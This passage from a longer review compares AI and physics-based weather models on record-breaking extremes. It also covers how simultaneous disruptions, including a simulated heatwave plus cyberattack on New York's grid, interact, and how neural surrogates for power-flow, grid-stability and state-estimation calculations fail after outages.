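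In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that GraphCast succeeded by learning from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some of which had brought up to 126 mm of rain. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from such storms at 30 mm everywhere except around Dubai. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

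This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker than the evidence from the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain removes examples of heavier rainfall and also trains the model to predict that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm. The forecast would therefore probably have dropped somewhat even if GraphCast had originally predicted the Dubai rainfall in another way.

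GraphCast also underestimates extreme rain within its training range. For the five heaviest comparable storms of 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, it predicted 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing, the tendency of neural networks to lose small-scale detail. FuXi's forecast for Dubai supports this explanation, since it predicted 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less smoothing. A forecast that is too low therefore does not prove that a model cannot predict events more extreme than its training data.

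### Records for heat, cold and wind

A model's performance on a single storm may be due to luck. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined every heat, cold and wind record on land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. They counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

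They compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, three AI models that each give a single forecast instead of a range. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes). The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models underestimated the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records, and they predicted too few records overall. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if forecasts for each place were loosely capped near its old maximum. HRES showed this pattern much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

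### Why squared error mutes extremes

A forecast can fall short of extremes even if the model behind it has learned the odds perfectly. GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error. If *Y* is the temperature that follows and *c* is the forecast, the expected squared error is:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

The forecast does not affect the first term, the variance of the temperature. The second term is zero when *c* equals the mean, so training pushes the model towards the average of all the temperatures that could follow from the present weather. Statisticians call this average the conditional mean.

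Suppose a town's record temperature is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of 35 °C and a 20% chance of 45 °C. The mean is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 = 37 °C. A forecast of 37 °C has an expected squared error of 16, compared with 20 for a forecast of 35 °C and 80 for a forecast of 45 °C. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours 37 °C, a temperature that will not occur, and the forecast omits the 20% chance of breaking the record.

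Selecting only the days that broke records makes this look worse. On those days the forecast of 37 °C is always 8 degrees too low, while a forecaster who predicted 45 °C every day would be right, despite being 10 degrees too high on the other four days in five. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Selecting only record days can also produce errors that grow with the margin by which the record was broken. If several outcomes are possible, an ideal forecast of 37 °C is 4 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 41 °C and 8 degrees too low when it reaches 45 °C, so the error rises degree for degree even if the model has no cap on its predictions.

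Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other checks. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

Averaging also doesn't seem to explain all of HRES's advantage. A physics model that picked 35 or 45 °C with the correct odds, but independently of what happens, would have an average squared error of 0.8 × 100 = 80 on days that reach 45 °C. A constant forecast of 37 °C would do better on those days, with a squared error of 64. A sharper forecast is more accurate on record days only if it contains better information or leans towards extremes. Averaging should also matter least at short lead times, when few outcomes are still possible, but HRES had its largest advantage at those times.

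Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to measure the information in a forecast separately from its tendency to understate extremes. They converted each model's single-value forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts. If 45 °C often follows a forecast of 37 °C, the converted forecast gives 45 °C a high probability. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rain at every lead time they tested.

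The conversion used outcomes, including the records, from the same year it was then scored on, so it measures what a forecaster could ideally extract from the models. When every model started from the same data in a parallel test on records from 2022, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. Together, these results suggest that muting explains much of the AI models' poor performance, and that HRES may have had a real advantage for the first few days.

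### Forecasts that give probabilities

Forecasters can avoid the problem by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that represents the range of possible outcomes. In the example, an ideal ensemble of 50 members would have 40 at 35 °C and 10 at 45 °C, giving a 20% chance of a record.

The Brier score measures how accurate such probabilities are. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Always forecasting the correct probability of 20% gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Always forecasting 0%, as the single forecast of 37 °C implies, gives 0.20. The first score is a fifth lower, so the first forecast has a skill of 20% relative to the second.

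In October 2026, two groups responded to Zhang and colleagues using ensembles. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and defined records much as Zhang and colleagues had. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely publish raw output.

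| Ensemble | Brier skill for record heat, three days ahead | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 0% (the reference) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. In about two out of five records, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was as hot as the actual weather. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded the forecasts of all 50 members, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave such heat a substantial probability.

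The correction removes nearly all of the difference in missed records. That part of the AI models' lead therefore reflects a known fault of the raw ensemble, whose members are too close together. A gap in the Brier score remains because the corrected ensemble predicts records too often. WeatherNext 2 predicted them almost exactly as often as they occurred.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still did better than the physics-based one: 50–52% of station records exceeded all of their members, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. But the AI ensembles still missed about half the local records, so they are not dependable for warning a particular town.

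In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested more models, more kinds of weather and larger margins above the old record. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They raised the threshold in steps above the old record, by up to two standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation in that month's extreme.

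Their main score compares the forecast probabilities with the outcome at every temperature above a threshold *u*:

S = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here *F(z)* is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, *x* is the actual temperature, and 1(*x* ≤ *z*) is 1 if *x* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The score counts every day, whether or not a record is broken, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms. With a 40 °C threshold, the ideal ensemble in the example scores 3.2 if the temperature reaches 45 °C and 0.2 if it stays at 35 °C.

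In two-day forecasts of heat records, the four AI ensembles improved on the physics-based score by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. In ten-day forecasts, the improvements were 2–10% and 26–46%. The improvement grew beyond the record, whereas a hard cap on the forecasts would be expected to shrink it.

However, only 28 cases of heat went that far beyond the record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the gain came from days without such heat. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so a model could beat it largely by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, although scoring only those cases favours whichever model predicts extremes too often.

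The evidence from record cold is stronger. In the 203 cases where temperatures actually fell below the cold record by the same margin, all four AI ensembles predicted the cold better than the physics-based ensemble did two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's score was roughly half that of the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

The results for wind were mixed. In two-day forecasts at the record wind speed, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based forecast, while the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another ensemble, U-Cast, had fallen about 5% behind the physics-based forecast. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead throughout.

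Which model predicts records most accurately can depend on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts, often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had scored each model against its own reference. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts from 2020, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references, so the AI models' weakness there is harder to attribute to the choice of reference.

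### Local records and new kinds of event

The October results refute the broad claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records. The best AI ensembles now forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble, at least for 2022. In November, Messori and colleagues still concluded that physics-based models forecast records better, but they excluded preprints from their review and found few independent tests of AI ensembles. Zhang's team is now repeating its evaluation on AI ensembles, according to Physics World.

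The cyclone result still holds, because that experiment removed a whole kind of event from the training data and neither of the other groups did. FourCastNet's reduced training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from any ocean. A temperature of 40 °C may be new to London, but a model trained on the whole globe has many examples of how air that hot behaves in places like Seville. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

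Forecasts of recent cyclones also do not show how AI models would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data, because models trained on decades of weather have had many strong cyclones to learn from. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, AI models generally predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models did, but tended to predict their strength less accurately. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the track but, unlike that model, made the winds too weak.

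Weather is a favourable case for two reasons. The laws of physics stay the same during a heatwave, whereas the broken lines in the invented utility's ice storm changed the relation between temperature and demand. The ensembles in the October comparisons also started from good data, namely ECMWF's estimates of the current weather, which combine a huge number of observations with a physics-based model. Neither comparison tested what happens when many of those observations are missing or false.

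## Do simultaneous disruptions do more harm than separate ones?

Two disruptions at once usually do more harm than either one alone. In a simulation of New York's power grid, a heatwave and a cyberattack together did far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In experiments on machine-learning models, however, combined stresses have usually raised error by about the sum of their separate effects or less.

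Suppose a demand forecast normally misses by 2%, by 6% in extreme cold, and by 5% when some sensor readings are false. The cold adds 4 points and the false readings add 3, so simple addition predicts an error of 9% when both happen. An error of 7% would be worse than with either disruption alone but better than the sum. An error of 14% would include 5 points that the separate effects do not explain. Statisticians call this difference the interaction:

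I = E(both) − E(first) − E(second) + E(neither)

*E* can be a model's error or any other measure of harm, such as the electricity a grid fails to deliver. If *I* is close to zero, engineers can test disruptions one at a time and add up the results. If *I* is large, they have to test combinations, and ten kinds of disruption already form 45 pairs.

### A heatwave and an attack on New York's grid

Avraam and colleagues simulated a summer day on New York State's grid, using generating capacity and demand from 2019. A simulated operator runs the power stations at the lowest cost possible within the limits of the stations and transmission lines. A simulated attacker with a limited budget anticipates the operator's response and disables whatever capacity will leave the most demand unserved. The researchers assumed that disabling a megawatt of transmission uses five times as much of the attacker's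 budget as disabling a megawatt of generation.

In the heatwave, demand is 9% higher than normal in every hour and every part of the state. Avraam and colleagues set this figure a fifth above 7.5%, the largest rise in peak demand that climate projections to 2050 implied for New York City.

| | Heatwave | Attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity unserved over 24 hours | 0 | 408 MWh | 2,401 MWh |
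| Largest shortfall | 0 | 253 MW | 722 MW |
| Hours with a shortfall | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Share of Long Island's demand unserved at 17:00 | 0 | 4% | 13% |

The heatwave alone left no demand unserved, so the separate effects add up to 408 MWh. The combination left almost six times as much unserved, but this was only about 0.4% of the state's demand, or an estimated 79,200 customers. The paper's abstract gives almost 600,000 customers, which matches a variant in which the attacker has twice the resources.

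Spare capacity explains most of the difference. Suppose the invented utility can supply 1,600 megawatts and demand is 1,500. A colder evening adds 80 megawatts of demand, but the 100 megawatts of spare capacity cover it and nobody loses power. On another evening, an attack disables 120 megawatts of generation, which removes all the spare capacity and leaves 20 megawatts of demand unserved. If both happen together, demand is 1,580 and supply is 1,480, so 100 megawatts go unserved, five times the sum of the separate effects.

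In the simulation, the attacker concentrated on Long Island's power stations because the island had little spare capacity. Its stations run close to full output on a summer evening, and its only link to the rest of the state's grid is nearly full too.

The combination is many times worse than the attack alone only when the attack alone does fairly little harm. If an attack on the invented utility disabled 500 megawatts, it would leave 400 unserved by itself and 480 with the cold, only a fifth more. Similarly, in the New York simulation, an attacker with twice the resources could cut off all of Long Island's normal demand at 17:00 without the heatwave. The heatwave raised the shortfall to 109% of normal demand, and the extra 9% was demand that the heat had created. When the researchers cut the resources needed to attack transmission to a third, relative to generation, up to a quarter of the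 state's electricity went unserved with or without the heatwave.

Avraam and colleagues also fed the shortfalls into a model of the economy. The heatwave and the attack each had a negligible effect alone but together cost about $2 million, out of a daily state output of about $4.3 billion. This is a lower bound, because the economic model assumes firms and households can replace electricity as easily as if they had years to adjust.

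The sixfold figure is approximate. The program that searches for the attacker's best plan may return one that is good but not the best, and a different plan could change the ratio. The simulated heat only raises demand, while real extreme weather can also damage equipment. Most importantly, the simulation contains no machine-learning model. Its operator knows the state of the grid and responds optimally, so the result concerns physical damage, not the accuracy of predictions.

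### Several shifts in a model's data

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, measured what combined shifts do to image classifiers. One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of simple drawings. The model has to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart while the colour of the shape, the colour of the background and the size vary. Every combination is equally common in the test images. The researchers distorted the training images in three ways:

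- **Spurious correlation:** nearly every square is red, nearly every ellipse yellow and nearly every heart blue, with 1% exceptions.
- **Low data drift:** some values are rare, so that the model sees few red shapes, for example.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values are missing, so that no training image has a purple background, for example.

Jeon and colleagues combined shifts by applying each one to a different attribute. In one version, for example, colour predicts shape and purple backgrounds are missing. They made 33 versions of each of five datasets: nine with one shift, 18 with two and six with all three. Three more datasets, of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue scans, contain shifts that arose naturally. In total, they tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, which involved more than 100,000 models.

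Jeon and colleagues' graphs, which do not give exact values, show that average accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose from one to two and then to three. Most methods did worse under combined shifts than under single ones, but the hardest shift often determined the result. Spurious correlation alone hurt accuracy more than the other two shifts did together, and adding another shift to it made almost no difference.

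This is probably because a model that has already failed has little accuracy left to lose. A network that looked only at colour would be right on a third of the balanced test images, no better than guessing among three shapes, so an unfamiliar background could hardly make it worse. Similarly, if the invented utility's fault detector misses a damaged sensor because nobody has opened a repair order, extreme cold cannot add another error for that sensor.

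The comparison of one, two and three shifts relies mainly on two datasets, because a fair test needs training sets of equal size. The researchers could arrange this for dSprites, with about 1,090 images in each set, and for CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with about 225. In a third dataset, the training set had 65 images for spurious correlation and 624 for low data drift, so a difference in accuracy could be due to the amount of data alone. The three natural datasets have no version with only one shift, so they cannot be used to measure how much harm a second shift adds.

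Jeon and colleagues also never broke two spurious correlations at once, which could produce a large interaction. Image classifiers can rely on several shortcuts, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) calls reducing them together an overlooked challenge. Suppose the fault detector relies only on repair orders and technicians' phone reports. If the repair orders stop, the phone reports may still reveal most faults, but a storm that stops both would leave the detector with neither source.

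Combined shifts may at least be easier to notice. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used standard statistical tests to compare incoming data with reference data. When 10% of the images were rotated, moved or zoomed, no test detected the change at any sample size. When the mix of classes changed as well, two of the tests detected the shift with only 50 samples. A crisis that disturbs the data in several ways might therefore set off an alarm sooner than a single mild disturbance.

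### Whether errors add up

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, express the joint effect of two stresses as a formula:

g(σ, ρ) = g₀ − aσ − bρ − cσρ

The margin *g* is how far a model's current performance is above the worst its users can accept, so the model is no longer fit for use once *g* falls below zero. The two stresses have strengths *σ* and *ρ*, scaled so that 0 means no stress. *g₀* is the margin without any stress, and *a* and *b* give the separate effects. The last term is the interaction. If *c* is zero, the effects add, and if *c* is positive, the stresses together reduce the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects.

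If *g₀* = 1, *a* = *b* = 0.6 and *σ* = *ρ* = 0.7, either stress alone reduces the margin by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, to 0.58. With both stresses and *c* = 0, the margin is 1 − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.16, so the model is still usable. With *c* = 0.5, the interaction subtracts another 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245, so the margin falls to −0.085 and the model fails.

Shakhovska and colleagues conjectured that combined stresses would compound and that this pattern might carry over from one field to another. They tested this on three datasets. The first contains 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war, used to predict which messages people forward most. The second contains 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, used to predict which posts attract the most engagement. The third is a standard set of breast-cancer measurements.

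The two stresses were a shortage of training examples and random errors in the training labels, such as a widely forwarded message labeled as little forwarded. The researchers fitted the formula to prediction error instead of the margin, with the signs reversed, so a positive *c* still means the stresses compound. The table compares the mildest and harshest conditions they tested. The last column shows the error without stress plus the separate effects.

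| Error | Neither stress | Few examples | 30% wrong labels | Both | If effects simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 20.9% | 29.8% | 32.9% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| Reddit | 24.4% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| Breast cancer | 5.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 30.9% | 27.1% |

Both stresses together were worse than either alone on all three datasets, but their combined effect on error exceeded the sum of their separate effects only for breast cancer. Over all the conditions tested, *c* was −0.033 for Telegram, −0.031 for Reddit and +0.025 for breast cancer. The 95% intervals for Telegram and breast cancer include zero. The Reddit interval, from −0.068 to −0.003, is just below zero, which suggests that the combined effect there is slightly smaller than the sum.

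These results are evidence against a general rule that combined stresses compound, but compounding could still occur in some cases. The breast-cancer interval runs from −0.098 to 0.126, so the data are compatible with up to about 13 extra percentage points of error. For Telegram and Reddit, each model chooses between two equally common answers, so guessing would give an error of 50%. As the error approaches 50%, a second stress can add less to it, which could hide an interaction.

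The choice of stresses matters as well. Too few examples and wrong labels both impair a model's training, but a storm affects a model that is already trained. Drift, the gradual change in what people write about and how they write, is a closer match. Shakhovska and colleagues did not fit *c* for drift, but their accuracy figures are enough to do the same calculation.

In that experiment, a classifier trained on 4,000 Telegram messages from January correctly classified 86.7% of other January messages. Training on only 300 messages lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and testing on messages from May lowered it by 20.4. Doing both lowered it by 25.7 points, well below the sum of 34.7. On Reddit, a shortage of examples and four years of drift together caused a drop of 27.2 points, while their separate drops add up to 36.7. The extra January messages were much less useful for classifying messages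 from May, so leaving them out did less harm.

In a further experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues imitated damaged or overloaded equipment by removing 85% of a model's weights and cutting the data used to calibrate its uncertainty to 20 cases. They describe the combined effect as additive here too.

Near-additive errors in text and clinical data are weak evidence about how a grid operator's models would behave, because the experiments do not closely resemble a crisis on a power grid. A demand forecast affects which power stations run, and so how close the grid comes to a shortage, while a prediction about a Telegram message does not change what happens to the message. The researchers also set the strength of each stress separately, but in an ice storm one disruption can worsen another, as when a power cut disables the sensors that would have revealed false readings. The wrong labels in the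 experiments were random, whereas an intruder would probably falsify the most important readings.

### Sudden failure when errors only add

A model can fail suddenly under combined stress even if *c* is zero. In the worked example, either stress alone at its full strength of 1 leaves a margin of 0.4, so engineers who tested the stresses separately would never see a failure. Together, the two stresses exhaust the margin once both reach about 0.83.

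In the Telegram figures, the model's error is 29.8% with few examples, 32.9% with wrong labels and 38.4% with both. If users can tolerate an error of up to 35%, the model is acceptable under either disruption alone but not under both together, even though the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

A physical limit can have the same result. Suppose the invented utility's dispatchers keep 100 megawatts in reserve to cover forecasting errors. Extreme cold alone makes the forecast 70 megawatts too low, and false readings alone make it 60 too low. The reserve covers either error. If both happen and the errors add, the forecast is 130 megawatts too low and 30 megawatts of demand go unserved. The disruptions therefore interact in their harm to customers, even though their effects on the model's error only add.

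Safeguards can also fail under different stresses. Shakhovska and colleagues trust a model only if it passes two checks. The first requires coverage of at least 88%, against a target of 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model's set of possible answers contains the true one. The second check measures how far the importance the model gives to each input has moved from a reference, where 0 means no change, and requires that the shift not exceed 0.20. They added it because, as they prove, a model can pass every test of its predictions and still rely on an input that will later mislead it.

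Drift mainly lowered coverage, while a shortage of examples mainly changed which inputs the model relied on. The Telegram experiment covered 25 combinations of five months and five training-set sizes. The model passed the coverage check in 13 and the input-reliance check in ten, but passed both in only four. By March, no version passed both. Those trained on 1,200 messages or fewer passed only the coverage check, and those trained on 2,400 or more passed only the input-reliance check.

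Many real safeguards back each other up, so users are protected as long as one of them works. Suppose the utility checks for wrong sensor readings in two ways, each of which catches 90% of them. A program compares neighbouring sensors, and technicians phone the substations to confirm odd values. An ice storm brings down the phone lines and produces 100 wrong readings. The program still works, so only ten get through. On a calm night, an intruder falsifies 100 readings and makes neighbouring sensors agree. The program misses them, but the technicians catch all but ten. If the intruder strikes during the storm, both safeguards fail and all 200 wrong readings get through, ten times as many as in the two separate events combined.

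## How do models for power grids and industrial control fail?

Grid models usually perform better under unusual demand than when the network has lost equipment. Many models that distinguish equipment faults from cyberattacks cannot report both at once.

### Fast substitutes for grid simulation

Operators try to run a grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any one component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, where *N* stands for all the components in service. An N-2 test removes two components.

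To check the criterion, a program removes each component in turn and calculates what would happen to the rest of the grid. This power flow calculation starts from the demand and generation at each junction, or bus, and the electrical properties of the lines. It gives the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. The answer has to satisfy a balance at each bus *i*:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ [Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)]

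*Pᵢ* is the net power that enters the grid at bus *i*, *V* and *θ* are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, and *G* and *B* describe the lines. Higher demand changes *Pᵢ* but not *G* or *B*. If the line between buses *i* and *k* fails, *Gᵢₖ* and *Bᵢₖ* become zero, so the equation itself changes.

Suppose three identical lines normally bring a total of 300 megawatts into the invented utility's largest city, and each can carry up to 130. A model trained on the intact grid predicts that each line carries a third of the total. If cold weather raises the total to 360 megawatts, the model correctly predicts 120 per line. If ice instead brings down one line while the total is still 300, the other two carry 150 each and overload. The model fails silently because it still predicts 100 per line, which is within the limit.

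Conventional programs solve the power-flow equations by the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a first guess step by step. It is precise but slow, and an operator may need thousands of solutions every five minutes. Checking the loss of two lines at once adds far more cases. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined data on about 17,000 lines at a utility in the eastern United States, which form about 144 million pairs. Neural networks that approximate the solver are attractive because they can process many cases in parallel.

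*Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested five neural networks trained only on intact grids. On a standard test grid with 14 buses, the lowest mean squared error among the five rose from 0.051 to 1.467 after the loss of one line. On a grid with 118 buses, it rose from 0.113 to 4.184. Because these errors are squared, the typical error grew about five- or sixfold. The network that did best on the intact 118-bus grid had the second-highest error of the five after a line loss.

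Training on outages greatly reduced error. When about 1% of the training cases included a lost line, the best network's error on the 14-bus grid fell from 1.467 to 0.141, and with 10% it fell to 0.078. However, that grid has only 20 lines and transformers, so even 1% probably covered most of the possible outages, and the networks may have needed little extrapolation.

### The Delft experiment

Power-flow calculations describe a grid that has settled after a disturbance. Operators also need to know what happens in the first seconds, when generators can fall out of sync. Time-domain simulation calculates this in many small time steps.

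At Delft University of Technology, Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025), in *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, trained a neural network to replace that calculation on a test grid with nine buses and three generators. The network, a DeepONet, receives the conditions just after a disturbance and outputs the voltages, currents, frequencies and angles over the next two seconds. One part of it turns the starting conditions *x₀* into coefficients *bₖ*, another part turns the time *t* into a set of curves *τₖ*, and the prediction is their weighted sum:

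F(x₀)(t) = Σₖ bₖ(x₀) τₖ(t)

The researchers compared disturbances to a generator's output, which can change by any amount, with disturbances to a line, which is either in service or not. For each kind, they trained models on 10,000 simulations, then tested them on similar cases and on cases outside the training range. The table gives the largest error in any generator's rotor angle.

| Disturbance | Training cases | Unfamiliar cases | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar |
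|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in generators' power | Up to 50% either way | Cuts of 50–70% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Loss of a line | One of four lines | One of two other lines | 0.01 | 4.14 |

The model's error grew fivefold for larger power changes and about 400-fold for unfamiliar line outages. Its errors were smallest on familiar line outages, so a held-out test would have made predicting outages look like its safest use when it was the most dangerous. Arowolo and colleagues suggest that the model failed because such neural networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines, which could be enough for a larger power change but not for a changed grid. Missing information doesn't explain the failure, since the inputs included the changed grid's electrical properties.

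Four layouts are very few to learn from, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model trained on hundreds would perform. It also included only cases in which the grid stayed stable, although operators most need a warning when it does not.

Retraining with 100 examples of the unfamiliar line losses reduced the errors in frequency by about two orders of magnitude, but made predictions for larger power changes slightly worse. Arowolo and colleagues doubt that operators could use this method in practice, because they would have to know in advance which outages to simulate, and could then have included them in the original training data.

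The network's benefit is its speed. It ran more than 300 times as fast as the conventional solver, after about 73 minutes of preparing data and training. The solver takes 0.2 seconds per simulation, so the network would make up for that preparation time after roughly 22,000 simulations. The Delft paper gives 6.9 million, but that figure comes from dividing the preparation time by the network's running time instead of by the time the network saves per simulation.

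### Unfamiliar outages and unfamiliar grids

Newer tests are more encouraging for graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout as an input. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) presents 859,800 solved power flow cases with up to two components out of service. On the 118-bus grid, three graph networks trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly when one or two components were out of service. Training on single losses also improved all three on double losses, so some of what they learned carried over to more severe damage.

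None of the three came close to the precision of the conventional solver, but that solver sometimes finds no answer. Starting from a standard first guess, it solved 95.2% of the test cases on a 57-bus grid, 65.7% on the 118-bus grid, 43.4% on a 500-bus grid and none on a 2,000-bus grid. The tests deliberately included some cases near the limit of what a grid can carry, and a better first guess would probably help. Still, a utility cannot assume that its conventional solver will always work as a fallback.

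Rivera and colleagues scored each model by the power mismatch at every bus, which is the amount by which its answer violates the balance equations. An engineer can calculate this from the inputs and the answer, without knowing the true solution, and so could detect a wrong prediction for an overloaded line. But the check works only if the inputs are right. If an intruder has made a broken line appear to be in service, an answer that satisfies the equations perfectly will describe the wrong grid.

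Some graph neural networks handle unfamiliar outages well. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, a 2025 paper on choosing the cheapest workable generator settings, a network trained only on intact grids stayed within 3% of the optimal cost after single outages in two datasets. In a third dataset, the gap reached 6.9% on the 118-bus grid, where the pattern of flows differed most from the training data. A small cost gap also does not prove that the settings keep every line within its limits.

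*PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports small errors even after random double line losses. On the 14-bus grid, the average voltage error rose from 0.033% to 0.072% of the nominal voltage. This suggests that such models do not always fail after an outage, but it is evidence of extrapolation only if the training data contained no double losses.

Transferring a model to a completely different grid remains harder. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three graph networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Training on the small grids together worked about as well as training on the best one alone, but still clearly worse than training on the 500-bus grid itself. Randomly changing the lines' electrical properties during training reduced one model's error by up to 54.6%. Extra random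 outages helped one model but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the simulated grids could not have worked.

### Demand forecasts in extreme weather

A demand forecasting model predicts demand over the coming hours from the weather, the calendar and recent demand. It relies on customers responding to the weather as they did in the training data. Recent tests suggest that this assumption mostly holds in moderately extreme weather.

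*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasts for California over 48 hours and finds that the average error was only 3.4% larger above 30 °C (an average error of 1,000 megawatts would become 1,034). The correlation between temperature and the size of the error was 0.16, so a linear relation with temperature accounts for less than 3% of the variation in error size. For Texas, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports an average error of 2.07% on 142 extreme events in 2024 and 2025, which would be a respectable result in ordinary weather.

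Neither result shows how a forecast would do in a crisis like the one in Texas in February 2021. Temperatures above 30 °C are common in California, and the Texas test period began almost three years after that storm. Statistical definitions of extreme weather tend to include a lot of fairly familiar weather. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as at least three days in a row with minimum temperatures in the coldest 5% for that month, and a heatwave as at least three days in a row with maximum temperatures in the hottest 5%. By these definitions, extreme weather makes up 6.2–9.8% of the test hours on five grids. The February 2021 storm was about 8 °C colder than the cold-snap threshold, so a good average over the extreme hours could hide a very poor forecast for that storm.

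Broken lines, as in the hypothetical ice storm, are a separate problem, but a model could receive information about the damage directly. *ElecLoad* (2026) proposes a forecasting system that takes descriptions of events, such as extreme weather or power-system events, as input and estimates when each will affect demand. It also accounts for how events interact and how demand recovers. In the ice storm, such a system would need a timely and accurate description of the damage, which is hard to obtain if the substation readings are false.

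### Estimating the state of a grid

Operators cannot measure everything on a grid, so they use a program called a state estimator. It combines the available readings with a map of the network and outputs the likely voltage at every bus. The readings contain small errors even on a normal day, but a crisis can also make the map wrong, remove readings, or make many of them wrong at once.

A power grid's layout changes often even without a crisis. Li, Drgona and colleagues found 137 changes in line status, 46 bus splits or merges, and more than 300 generator starts or stops in one day's records from a real utility. Many of these probably had routine causes, such as maintenance or a change in the cheapest mix of power stations.

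They then tested standard methods of detecting abnormal readings on simulated data. They trained the methods that needed it on ten network layouts and tested them on three new ones. Ordinary switching set off false alarms, and the results worsened as the layout became less like those in training. A detector that used the network map avoided the problem, but Li had helped to develop it. The comparison graphs anomaly scores but gives no error rates, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

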